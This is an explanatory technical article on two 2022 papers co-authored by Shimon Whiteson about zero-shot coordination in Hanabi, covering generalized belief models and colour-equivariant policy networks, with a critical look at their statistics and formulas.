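# Shimon Whiteson's work on zero-shot coordination: generalized beliefs and equivariant networks

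## The problem of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

Zero-shot coordination is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The aim is to train agents separately so that they cooperate well when they first meet, with no chance to agree on signals beforehand. Ad hoc teamwork is a broader problem, in which the partner may be any agent or person. Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, co-authored two papers on these problems in 2022. Both use the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test.

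*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, by Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and presents a model that infers hidden cards from the play of unfamiliar partners. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), appeared at NeurIPS and builds the interchangeability of Hanabi's colours into the neural network that chooses moves. Darius Muglich is first author of both papers, Whiteson is fourth of five, and Jakob Foerster, Whiteson's former doctoral student, is last. Christian Schroeder de Witt also worked on both, Luisa Zintgraf only on the first, and Elise van der Pol, then at Microsoft Research, only on the second. In the slides for their ICML talk, Muglich and colleagues credited both Whiteson's lab and Foerster's.

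Whiteson joined Oxford in 2015, after a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and eight years at the University of Amsterdam. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 136* (December 2025) introduced him as a professor at Oxford and a senior staff research scientist at Waymo UK. Waymo, a driverless-car company, bought his spin-out, Latent Logic, in 2019.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark for cooperative AI. The deck has fifty cards in five colours (white, yellow, green, blue and red) and five ranks. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

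On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand, which uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. A player can play a card without knowing what it is. If the card comes next in its stack, it stays there; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three fuse tokens. The team scores one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all three fuse tokens.

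Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose a player holds one red card, a 1 that the team can use immediately, and the partner points it out by colour. The partner has told the player only that the card is red, but the player can infer that the partner had little reason to mention it unless it was playable. According to Bard and colleagues, human beginners reason this way in their first game.

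Other signals work only because the players share a convention, a possibly arbitrary rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal one. Whiteson's earlier work on Hanabi was about getting machines to discover such rules. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2018; presented at ICML 2019), of which he was one of eight authors, introduced a method that keeps a public belief. This is a probability distribution over everybody's hidden cards that any player can compute from what all of them have seen. At each turn, an imaginary coordinator with access only to public information lists one action for every hand the acting player might be looking at. The player takes the action listed for the hand they see. Since everyone has the list, everyone can then rule out the hands for which it prescribed a different action.

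The resulting agents averaged 24.174 points in two-player Hanabi, a record at the time, and conveyed roughly 40% of their information about the cards through conventions. In one easily spotted convention, the partner followed a hint of "red" or "yellow" by playing its newest card in more than 80% of cases, although nothing in the rules links those colors to the newest card. The partner can decode the hint because all players have the same list of instructions. A newcomer from another training run would have a different list.

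### Self-play and cross-play

All this work uses a formal model called the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$, which in Hanabi includes both hands, the remaining deck, the stacks and the tokens. Each agent $i$ receives an observation $o_t^i$ that covers only part of the state, and chooses an action $a_t^i$. The actions move the game to a new state, and all agents receive the same reward. An agent's action-observation history, $\tau_t^i$, is the ordered record of its actions and observations up to step $t$. A policy $\pi^i(a_t^i \mid \tau_t^i)$ gives the probability of each action after a given history. For two players, $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is the pair's expected total reward, possibly with later rewards counting for less.

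In self-play, a single training run controls both players, adjusts $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ together to maximize $J$, and is tested with the same pair. Cross-play takes the first player from one run and the second from another, $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2)$, and averages over many such pairs. The difference matters less in purely competitive two-player games such as chess. Bard and colleagues point out that different equilibria of those games are interchangeable, so a player who follows one is no worse off if the opponent follows another. In cooperative games, a player can do worse if the partner follows a different equilibrium.

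In the ICML paper, Muglich and colleagues illustrate the failure with two teams. The first team uses a green hint to signal that the receiver's rightmost card is playable, in addition to its literal meaning, and the second uses a yellow hint for the same purpose. The two policies are identical except that the colours are swapped, so they do equally well in self-play. They fail when a player from the first team is paired with one from the second. If the first player hints green to get the rightmost card played, the second takes the hint literally and does not play the card. If the second player hints green only to identify green cards, the first plays its rightmost card, which may be unplayable and lose the team a fuse.

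Trained agents do fail in this way. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, examined agents trained with the simplified action decoder (SAD), a self-play method described at the end of this section. One agent hinted the fifth colour to get its partner to discard its first card, but the partner, from a different training run, played its second card instead. In the ICML paper, thirteen SAD policies averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 6.26 in cross-play, although all thirteen came from the same training method and were about equally skilled.

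The cross-play figure should be treated with caution, because Hu and colleagues had measured only 2.52 for twelve SAD agents. Muglich and colleagues took their SAD agents from Hu and colleagues for both papers, but they use the lower number in the NeurIPS paper and do not explain the difference. If the other twelve agents were the same, adding a thirteenth that scored a perfect 25 with each of them would raise the average only to about 6.0, so the extra agent alone cannot account for the difference. The collapse is severe on either figure. The NeurIPS paper reports that SAD pairs lost all their fuses and scored nothing in 87.2% of cross-play games. Dividing the 2.52 average by the share of games that survived gives close to 20 points for each of those games, so the pairs mostly either scored nothing or played respectably.

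### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

The green and yellow teams could cooperate if they practised together or if one were told the other's code, but Hu and colleagues rule out both. They imagine several designers who must build agents separately, for games they do not yet know, as when cars from different manufacturers meet in traffic. The designers can agree only on a general method of training, and the problem is which one to choose. They cannot settle on "green means play", because they have no shared names for the colours, so the method can use only the structure of the game itself. The natural test of success is cross-play between agents from separate runs of the same method.

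Ad hoc teamwork does not assume that the partner's designer took part in the agreement. The partner may follow any policy, including one that wasn't designed for playing with strangers. The agent can usually learn about its partner as they interact, whereas zero-shot coordination, in the strict form that Hu and colleagues describe, fixes the agent's policy before the first meeting. Bard and colleagues suggested an intermediate setting for Hanabi, in which the agent receives ten games that its future partner played in self-play, then plays a single game with that partner.

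In the 2022 ICML paper, Muglich and colleagues address ad hoc teamwork. They want to improve play with agents that were not trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, such as SAD agents. They also use the term "zero-shot coordination" loosely, for cross-play between independent self-play agents. The 2022 NeurIPS paper addresses zero-shot coordination in the strict sense. It leaves ad hoc teamwork to future work, calling it "often an undefined problem setting" because success depends on which arbitrary partners one picks.

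### Four ways of training the agents

Both papers rely on agents from earlier training methods, as partners, as material to improve and as rivals to beat.

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) introduced SAD, a method meant to keep the benefits of the Bayesian Action Decoder without its elaborate public belief. During training, agents must sometimes act at random to explore, which obscures what their actions reveal because any action might have come from any hand. In SAD, each agent therefore picks two actions during training. The game carries out the exploratory action, while teammates receive the greedy action, the agent's current best choice, as an extra input. At test time the agents stop exploring, so the two actions are the same and the extra input is unnecessary. SAD makes it easier for a team to develop its own code, but does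 nothing to make that code the same from one training run to the next.

Independent Q-learning is an older, simpler method in which each agent estimates the total reward that will follow from each available action and treats all other agents as part of the environment. It also does nothing to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners, yet ten such agents in the NeurIPS paper averaged 10.53 in cross-play, well above SAD's 2.52. Their self-play average was 23.15.

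Other-play (OP), the method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, attacks arbitrary codes directly. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged; in Hanabi, any of the 120 ways of permuting the five colours will do. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after the relabelling $\phi$, other-play looks for

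$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

the policy with the best average score against randomly relabelled versions of its partner. In practice each player sees every training game through its own random recolouring, so a rule such as "green means play the rightmost card" stops paying off.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers, where two strangers win only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, and separate runs settle on different ones. Other-play agents pull the 0.9 lever, the only one they can single out without prior agreement. In Hanabi, adding other-play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. Other-play does not remove every private code. One of their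 agents used hints of any colour to get the fifth card played. This rule stays the same under every permutation of the colours, but a stranger has no way of knowing it.

A year later, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced off-belief learning (OBL), a method that does not need a list of symmetries. The agent chooses its best action assuming that a fixed policy $\pi_0$ took all past actions and that the new policy it is learning, $\pi_1$, will take all future ones. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, past actions carry no hidden message, so when a hint shows that a card is green, the agent infers nothing else from it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues prove that the method has exactly one solution for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed level of randomness in the new policy, so separate runs should arrive at the same policy.

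In Hanabi the runs came very close to doing so, scoring 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. These scores also allow a rough estimate of how much conventions help and hurt. Compared with this convention-free play, SAD agents score about three points more in self-play but over fourteen points less in cross-play, even on the higher of their two cross-play figures. Off-belief learning can also recover most of the three points. The researchers use the finished policy as the new $\pi_0$ and train again, which lets agents draw inferences from one another's actions one layer at a time. By the fourth round, the cross-play score had reached 23.76.

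In the ICML paper, Muglich and colleagues object that off-belief learning rules out a large class of behaviours, and they doubt that agents must avoid forming conventions to cooperate. The objection has less force against later rounds of off-belief learning, which reintroduce conventions, but only those that develop from the previous round. It does apply when the partner already exists and has its own conventions, because restricting one agent's training doesn't change how the other behaves. For that case, they let the policies form any conventions and train a separate belief model to decode them.

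## Inferring hidden cards from the play of unseen partners

How much a player can learn from a hint depends on how the partner chooses hints. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, makes this exact. Let $x$ be one possible history of the game so far, including the cards that player $i$ cannot see, and let $b^i(x)$ be the probability that player $i$ assigns to it. The partner, player $j$, then takes action $a$, and player $i$ observes $o$. The new probability of $x$ is

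$$b_{\text{new}}^i(x) = \frac{b^i(x)\;\pi^j(a \mid x)\;P(o \mid x, a)}{\sum_{y} b^i(y)\;\pi^j(a \mid y)\;P(o \mid y, a)}.$$

The numerator is the old probability of a history, times the chance that the partner would have acted this way in it, times the chance of the resulting observation. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible history $y$, so the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a player thinks a card is playable with probability 0.5. The partner gives a certain hint with probability 0.9 if the card is playable and 0.2 if it is not. After the hint, the probability that the card is playable rises to $0.45/(0.45+0.10)$, or about 0.82. If the partner follows the opposite convention, 0.9 and 0.2 swap, and the same hint lowers the probability to about 0.18. A player who assumes the wrong convention is therefore worse off than one who ignores the implied meaning and stays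 at 0.5.

The formula requires the partner's policy, $\pi^j$, which a player doesn't know when paired with a stranger. It also requires a sum over all possible histories. Before any hints, and ignoring what the partner's visible hand rules out, a player's five cards could be any of about nine million sequences.

In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) avoided the sum but still needed the policy. They generated games with one fixed policy and trained a neural network to predict a player's hand from that player's history. They then used the predictions for search, in which a player simulates how the game might continue after each possible move. In two-player Hanabi, this raised one policy's self-play average from 24.08 to 24.48. Search with exact beliefs reached 24.52, but took 215 seconds per game instead of 47 and ran out of memory when players held seven cards. The learned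 beliefs were reliable only while the partner followed the policy that generated the training games. When both players searched, and so departed from that policy, the average fell to 24.34.

### A belief model trained on many partners

In the ICML paper, Muglich and colleagues trained a belief model on games played by several policies and used it on partners outside that set. They call the result a generalized belief. The trained policies play many games in parallel simulators, which store the games in a buffer. The belief model learns from random samples of these games, and the simulator can supply the correct answers because it tracks every card.

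The model first turns each observation into numbers. An observation in Hanabi has many features, such as the last action, the cards that a hint pointed out and the size of the deck. Muglich and colleagues give each value of each feature its own learned vector of 128 numbers, so the table of vectors grows with the sum of the number of values each feature can take. A separate vector for every possible combination would require an impossibly large table, because the number of combinations is the product of those numbers. Another layer then merges all the vectors from one turn into a single vector of 256 numbers, which goes to a transformer. The transformer compares every input with every other, so with $K$ features per turn, merging reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of $K^2$. Muglich and colleagues found that this reduction made an otherwise prohibitive computation practical.

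The transformer reads up to 80 turns and predicts the hidden cards $c_1, \dots, c_H$ one after another:

$$b_t^i \approx \prod_{h=1}^{H} \psi_\theta(c_h \mid c_1, \dots, c_{h-1}, \tau_t^i).$$

Here $b_t^i$ is player $i$'s belief at step $t$, $\psi_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ is its adjustable weights. Each prediction depends on the earlier ones because the cards in a hand constrain one another. For example, if the first card is the only red 5, no other card in the hand can be a red 5.

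Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log \psi_\theta$ for the cards actually in the hand. A model that is certain of every card and always right scores 0. A score of 1.609, the natural logarithm of 5, can mean that about five equally likely candidates remain for each card, as when a player knows a card's rank but not its colour. Because the score is an average, a hand of two known cards and three with about fifteen equally likely candidates each would also score about 1.609.

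A model of this kind could work out a stranger's convention from earlier turns. Suppose, in the example above, that the two opposite conventions are equally likely at first. The first hint gives no information about its card, because the average partner gives it with probability 0.55 whether or not the card is playable. But if the card later turns out to have been playable, the probability of the first convention rises to 0.82, and the next such hint raises the chance that its card is playable from 0.5 to about 0.70. The transformer receives the whole history, so it has the information to make such inferences. Muglich and colleagues did not test whether it makes them or relies on habits that all the partners share.

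### Predicting the cards of held-out partners

Muglich and colleagues used two pools of policies, the thirteen SAD policies described above and twelve other-play (OP) policies they trained themselves. For each pool, they trained eight belief models on the games of one policy, six on the games of six policies and six on the games of twelve. They tested the models on 20,000 games played by policies not used in training. They also trained a belief model on the test partner's games to show how well a model could do with full access to that partner.

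The lower baseline is the grounded belief, which includes only what follows from the rules. It is computed by counting the unseen cards and removing those that hints exclude. A hint that the second and fourth cards are red also shows that the others are not. The grounded belief ignores why the partner gave the hint, so a model that predicts better must be using information implied by the partner's choice of hint.

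The models trained on several policies predicted an unseen partner's cards almost as accurately as the model trained on that partner. They did better than the single-policy models, and Muglich and colleagues recommend training on many policies, since nobody can choose a stranger's conventions in advance. The transformer also predicted unseen partners' cards better than the older type of recurrent network that Hu and colleagues had used for learned belief search. It remains unexplained how a model trained on twelve OP policies could be tested on an unseen OP partner, since that pool has only twelve policies.

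### What the model revealed about conventions

Belief models can also help show what a convention communicates. Muglich and colleagues trained a second version, the semantic belief, to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or neither, instead of its exact identity. For each held-out partner, they compared the model's error with the highest cross-play score the partner achieved with any training policy. They expected the error to be lower when the partner resembled a policy the model had seen in training.

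This relationship was clearer with the semantic belief for SAD partners, while for OP partners it also held for exact identities. Muglich and colleagues conclude that SAD conventions mostly indicate what the receiver should do with a card, while OP conventions help to identify it. That is plausible, but the correlations rest on few partners.

They also looked at the learned vectors for each feature and found that the vectors varied most for three features: which cards a hint had pointed out, the last action, and the number of cards left in the deck. They infer from this that the policies send most of their implied information through these features. This is weak evidence, because the same features carry much of the literal information, so the model would need to distinguish their values even if partners had no conventions.

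*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures conventions more directly. It computes the exact probability, based on the rules alone, that each played card would fail, then subtracts the actual failure rate. For agents trained with off-belief learning, which first removes conventions and then reintroduces them in layers, this gap rose from 1.6 percentage points in the first round of training to 19.9 in the fourth. A positive gap does not require an arbitrary code, since a partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also produces one. The calculation accounts for the constraints between cards in a hand, whereas Muglich and colleagues' grounded belief treats each card separately. When Fukushima and colleagues treated the cards separately, their estimate for pairs of human players rose from 26.2 to 28.2 points, so the simpler baseline somewhat exaggerates how much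 information conventions convey.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) then tested the effect of removing conventions. They blocked agents from playing cards in situations where the gap was large, and compared the loss with that from blocking equally frequent plays at random. Blocking one such situation lowered the score little more than the random control did, because the agents made some of the blocked plays in other situations. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the separate losses added up to only 0.77. An agent can therefore convey the same message in several ways, which a ranking of features by their variance would not show. They also found that human players can use a hint about one card to signal that another is playable. Humans play cards on such hints only rarely, but no round of off-belief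 learning comes close to the human gap in these plays.

### From better beliefs to better play

A player who knows more about their cards still has to decide how to play them, so Muglich and colleagues tried two ways of turning the belief into a policy.

The first is search. On its turn, the agent draws possible hands from the belief model and simulates each legal move 200 times. In each simulation, a policy chosen at random from the training pool plays the partner. The agent then picks the move with the best average result. It uses the belief model to interpret the stranger's past moves, but still simulates future play with familiar partners.

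Muglich and colleagues also used the belief model to help train a best response, a policy that learns to score as well as possible with the whole training pool. They gave this policy the belief model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model makes its predictions. Reward alone is a weak signal for learning to interpret many partners, because a game's score doesn't identify which hint the agent misread. The belief model, however, has already learned from the correct cards. For comparison, they trained another best response without the hidden state.

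They randomly chose six policies from each pool to train both the belief model and the best responses, which left seven SAD and six OP policies as test partners. The table gives the average scores.

| Test partners and source of the belief | Belief input to best response | No search | Search with single-policy beliefs | Search with generalized belief |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAD partners, SAD beliefs | No | 10.29 | 11.32 | 12.01 |
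| SAD partners, SAD beliefs | Yes | 12.36 | 12.03 | 12.47 |
| OP partners, OP beliefs | No | 17.49 | 17.81 | 18.31 |
| OP partners, OP beliefs | Yes | 18.30 | 17.99 | 18.41 |
| OP partners, SAD beliefs | No | 17.49 | 18.47 | 18.54 |
| OP partners, SAD beliefs | Yes | 18.11 | 18.68 | 18.99 |

The belief input raised the best response's score from 10.29 to 12.36 with SAD partners and from 17.49 to 18.30 with OP partners. With SAD partners, practising with a pool seems to have helped more than the belief did. The SAD policies averaged 6.26 in cross-play with one another, so the best response scored about four points higher without the belief, and the belief added about two more. Even with the belief, its score with SAD partners is only about half the maximum and far below SAD's self-play average.

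### How strong is the evidence?

Muglich and colleagues write that the belief gives the best response a "highly statistically significant edge" with both pools, but their own tests support this only for SAD. They shuffled the results of the two methods many times and counted how often the difference was at least as large as the real one. The p-value was below 0.0001 with SAD partners but about 0.06 with OP partners, which is significant only at the lenient 0.1 level. The ICML paper gives nine such p-values. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine to correct for the number of tests leaves only two significant results, both with SAD partners: the gain from the belief input, and the gain from generalized search for a best response without that input.

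The strong SAD result comes from seven partners. With one average score per partner, seven for each method, an ordinary permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003. The published value is lower, so the test must have used more results, probably from individual games. Playing more games with these seven partners makes it more certain that the belief helped with them, but adds little evidence about SAD agents in general.

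The design also does not show whether the best response needed a generalized belief. Muglich and colleagues never trained a best response with the hidden state of a single-policy belief, so the gain might come partly from having any pretrained model of the cards. They did compare the two kinds of belief for search. When the best response had no belief input, search with the generalized belief beat search with single-policy beliefs by 0.69 points for SAD and 0.50 for OP, with p-values of roughly 0.08 and 0.04. When the best response already had the belief input, search with the generalized belief added almost nothing. They reasonably infer that the trained policy had made the computationally demanding search unnecessary.

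Muglich and colleagues regard the experiment with SAD beliefs and OP partners as evidence of generalization to a different population. The belief input raised the score from 17.49 to 18.11 (p ≈ 0.045). But the ordinary OP experiment has the same starting score of 17.49, which suggests that it used the same best-response agent, trained with OP partners. If so, only the belief model was applied to a new population. The populations are also related, since the OP agents were trained with SAD too. And search with beliefs from single SAD policies scored 18.47, close to the 18.54 with the generalized belief. Oddly, the best result with OP partners came from SAD beliefs (18.99) rather than OP beliefs (18.41), which should fit those partners better. The standard errors are around 0.8 points, so this difference is probably noise, but gains of half a point elsewhere in the OP results may be too.

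"Unseen" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments, because partners within a pool differed only in their random seed. Their conventions can still be incompatible, as SAD's cross-play score shows, but they may share habits that a person or a differently designed agent lacks. Muglich and colleagues tested neither kind of partner. The slides for their ICML talk show that the belief model learned from self-play games, in which each policy had a partner that shared its conventions. A stranger who keeps misreading the agent's hints may create situations that were rare in those games. The loss that Hu and colleagues found when both players searched came from a much milder mismatch.

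### Learned beliefs since 2022

In Hanabi, learned beliefs have since been most useful to agents that play with copies of themselves. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, combined an approximate belief with a new search method. This matched or beat searches that used exact beliefs, and took about a hundredth as long as the slowest of them. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, used the same approach in Ataraxos, which is best known for superhuman play at the board game Stratego. Ataraxos also set new Hanabi records with two, three, four and five players. However, its belief network learns only from self-play games of its own final policy, so it gets no practice in interpreting the play of partners with other conventions.

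The choice of training games can also make a belief model useless. In *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Pritz and Leung (2025) trained a belief model on games in which agents moved at random, then gave its predictions to agents as they learned. This improved the final results in three of four small tasks. In the fourth, two of ten agents knew where the best rewards were, and the others could find out only by watching them move. Random movements don't reveal where the rewards are, so the model couldn't learn to infer this, and the agents did poorly. This result supports Muglich and colleagues' decision to train on games played by skilled policies with real conventions.

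Other researchers infer facts about the partner instead of hidden cards. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to estimate a new partner's type of strategy and switch to a suitable response during play. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a small Bayesian model that infers which task a teammate is doing and interrupts a language-model agent when the agent's plan no longer fits.

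Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) cite the ICML paper in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, which studies coordination when the partner can move out of sight, a problem that does not arise in Hanabi. In their main test, a cooperative cooking game, each agent sees only a small square around itself. A belief network learns from recorded games to predict where the partner is and what it will do next. As in the 2022 best response, the policy receives the network's internal state. Training the policy does not change the belief network, so the network is trained only to predict.

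Yang and colleagues also tested how much the belief depends on good training partners. In one kitchen layout with twelve unseen partners, adding the belief network to an existing method raised the average reward from 163.3 to 183.1. They then improved the model that generates training partners so that it distinguished styles of play that look alike from a limited view. With these partners, the same belief network raised the reward from 181.6 to 249.0. Switching off the belief in the trained agent lowered its score, most of all with the partners who were out of sight most often.

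## Building the game's symmetries into the policy network

A belief model decodes a partner's conventions after they have formed. In the NeurIPS paper, Muglich and colleagues try to prevent one kind of convention from forming by building networks that cannot favour one colour of card over another.

The 120 colour permutations of Hanabi form a group. This means that applying one permutation after another always gives a permutation in the set, and that the set includes the permutation that changes nothing and an inverse that undoes each permutation. The set also contains smaller groups. If the five colours are arranged in a circle, the five rotations form a group called $C_5$, and the rotations and reflections together form a group of ten called $D_{10}$. Ten permutations picked at random would rarely form a group, because combining two of them would usually give one outside the selection.

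Let $g$ be a permutation, $g\tau$ the history $\tau$ with all its colours relabelled, and $ga$ the relabelled action. A hint of one colour becomes a hint of another, while plays and discards stay as they are. A policy is equivariant if

$$\pi(ga \mid g\tau) = \pi(a \mid \tau)$$

for every permutation in the group, every action and every history. If such an agent hints red in one situation, it must hint green in the same situation with red and green swapped. It can still use colours, but "green means play the rightmost card" breaks the rule unless every other colour means the same.

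This formula follows from Muglich and colleagues' definition of an equivariant network. The formula they print for policies, $\pi(ga \mid \tau) = \pi(a \mid g\tau)$, omits an inverse. The omission makes no difference when $g$ swaps two colours, but it matters when $g$ rotates them. Suppose $g$ turns white into yellow, yellow into green, green into blue, blue into red and red into white. An agent that hinted white should hint yellow after the relabelling, but under the printed formula it would hint red.

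### Averaging over relabellings

The symmetrizer turns any network $\psi$ into an equivariant one:

$$S(\psi)(\tau) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\,\psi(g\tau).$$

Here $G$ is the chosen group of permutations and $|G|$ is its size. For each permutation, the symmetrizer relabels the history, runs the network and undoes the relabelling in the output. It then averages the results.

To see why this works, relabel the history by some $h$ in the group and write $k$ for $gh$:

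$$S(\psi)(h\tau) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\,\psi(gh\tau) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} h\,k^{-1}\,\psi(k\tau) = h\,S(\psi)(\tau).$$

As $g$ runs through the group, $k$ takes each value in the group exactly once, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. Relabelling the history therefore relabels the output. The set must be a group because otherwise $k$ could fall outside it.

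Training the symmetrized network directly requires running the original network once per permutation, which Muglich and colleagues found takes too much computation for large groups. They offer two options that require less. One is to apply random permutations from $G$ to the training data, much as other-play does, and symmetrize the agent after training. The other is to take an agent trained with any self-play method and symmetrize it only at test time. Both are meant to produce an equivariant agent without using the symmetrizer during training.

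### What the lever game shows about the two options

The ten-lever game, with its nine 1-point levers and one worth 0.9, shows how much this can matter. The nine are interchangeable, so an equivariant policy must pull each of them equally often. If $p$ is the total probability of pulling one of the nine, two players with this policy earn on average

$$\frac{p^2}{9} + 0.9\,(1-p)^2.$$

This is 0.9 when both always pull the 0.9 lever ($p = 0$), and only about 0.11 when both always choose among the nine ($p = 1$). The best equivariant policy is therefore to pull the 0.9 lever, and Muglich and colleagues conclude that players who train under the constraint will both learn to do so.

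Symmetrizing an agent after training gives a different result. Suppose self-play has taught an agent to pull one particular 1-point lever. The symmetrizer makes it choose evenly among all nine 1-point levers, but never the 0.9 lever, because no symmetry maps a 1-point lever to that one. Two symmetrized agents therefore match one time in nine. Independently trained self-play agents already matched that often, since each had settled on one of the nine at random. So symmetrizing doesn't help the agent coordinate with strangers, and it makes the agent match its training partner only one time in nine instead of every time.

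Training under the constraint may still miss the 0.9 lever. If the partner starts by pulling all ten levers equally often, pulling a 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average, while pulling the 0.9 lever earns only 0.09. A learner that follows this small advantage moves towards the nine 1-point levers. The 0.9 lever becomes the better choice once the partner pulls it more than about 11% of the time, so small random differences at the start can decide the outcome.

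Hanabi leaves more room for improvement. The networks in the NeurIPS paper estimate the value of each move, and the symmetrizer averages these estimates on every turn. A safe move with fairly high estimates in all the relabelled runs can then have a higher average than a risky move that scores best in only a few.

### What averaging does to memory

The symmetrizer's formula applies to whole histories, but the Hanabi agents read one observation at a time and store the past in a memory. They use long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which keep two lists of numbers and update them every turn. Let $m_t$ stand for both lists, $o_t$ for the new observation and $F$ for the update. Muglich and colleagues average the memory over the relabellings:

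$$m_t = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} F(g\,o_t,\, m_{t-1}).$$

All the relabelled runs then start the next turn from the same memory, which removes colour information. If the first observation includes a red hint, a rotation that turns red into green only reorders the terms of the sum, so the memory is identical. The same happens every turn, and the rotation can differ from turn to turn, so the memory doesn't even preserve whether two hints on different turns named the same colour.

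The agent can still remember facts that don't depend on colour, such as the positions of hinted cards. It also still has the literal content of hints, because it sees the colours in the current observation, and Hanabi's standard encoding repeats every turn what hints have established about each card. But it loses colour information that only the history contains, such as the order in which the partner hinted colours, which can help the agent work out what the partner meant.

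The symmetrized network is equivariant when it averages the memory, because relabelling the history leaves the averaged memory unchanged and the reordering argument still works. Muglich and colleagues state that the network is equivariant however it treats the memory, but this isn't true of the alternative they also tested, which keeps only the memory from the run with the original colours. For example, a network might remember the colour of the first hint, then play a card if it was red and discard if it was green. After a red hint, all the relabelled runs share the memory of red, so all of them choose to play. After a green hint, all of them discard. Recolouring the game changes the agent's move from a play to a discard, so the policy is not equivariant.

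A third option is to give each relabelled run its own memory and average only the outputs. This follows the original formula exactly and keeps the colour information, but requires storing ten memories for $D_{10}$. Muglich and colleagues compare only the first two options. With independent Q-learning agents, averaged memory gave a cross-play score of 13.62 and original-colour memory 13.32, against 10.53 without the symmetrizer. The difference between the two versions is within error, so most of the gain does not seem to depend on exact equivariance.

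### Results in Hanabi

To test the first option, Muglich and colleagues trained ten agents with permutations from $C_5$ and ten with permutations from $D_{10}$, then symmetrized each set with its own group. They compared these with twelve other-play agents that Hu and colleagues had trained on all 120 permutations. Each pair played 5,000 games. The errors are standard errors, and the last column gives the share of games in which the team lost all its fuses.

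| Agents | Cross-play score | Games lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other-play | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 30.8% |
| Trained and symmetrized with $C_5$ | 15.45 ± 0.47 | 24.3% |
| Trained and symmetrized with $D_{10}$ | 16.08 ± 0.42 | 19.7% |

The $C_5$ agents' lead over other-play is well within error, and the $D_{10}$ agents' lead of 0.76 is about one standard error of the difference. The equivariant agents lost fewer games outright. But dividing each score by the share of games the agents survived gives about 22 points per survived game for other-play and 20 for the $D_{10}$ agents, so the $D_{10}$ agents seem to have played more safely rather than better all round.

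The experiment's design also makes it hard to tell what caused the difference in scores. Muglich and colleagues warn that batch size, the number of graphics processors and the choice of random seeds can all change cross-play scores considerably, yet the other-play agents came from an earlier project. Scores for the new agents before symmetrizing would separate the effect of the training from that of the symmetrizer, but the paper doesn't report them.

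The test of the second option is cleaner because the same agents play with and without the symmetrizer. The OBL agents come from the fifth round of off-belief learning.

| Agents | Score before | Score after $D_{10}$ | Games lost before | Games lost after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAD | 2.52 ± 0.34 | 3.61 ± 0.39 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 ± 0.78 | 13.62 ± 0.65 | 39.4% | 33.3% |
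| Other-play | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 16.48 ± 0.53 | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| OBL | 23.77 ± 0.06 | 23.89 ± 0.04 | 0.56% | 0.22% |

All four scores rose, by about three standard errors for Q-learning, two for SAD and less than two for other-play and OBL, judging by the printed errors alone. Muglich and colleagues report permutation-test p-values below 0.01 for Q-learning, SAD and other-play, but between 0.08 and 0.10 for OBL. After symmetrizing, the other-play agents also scored slightly higher (16.48) than the agents trained specially for $D_{10}$ (16.08), though this difference is within error too.

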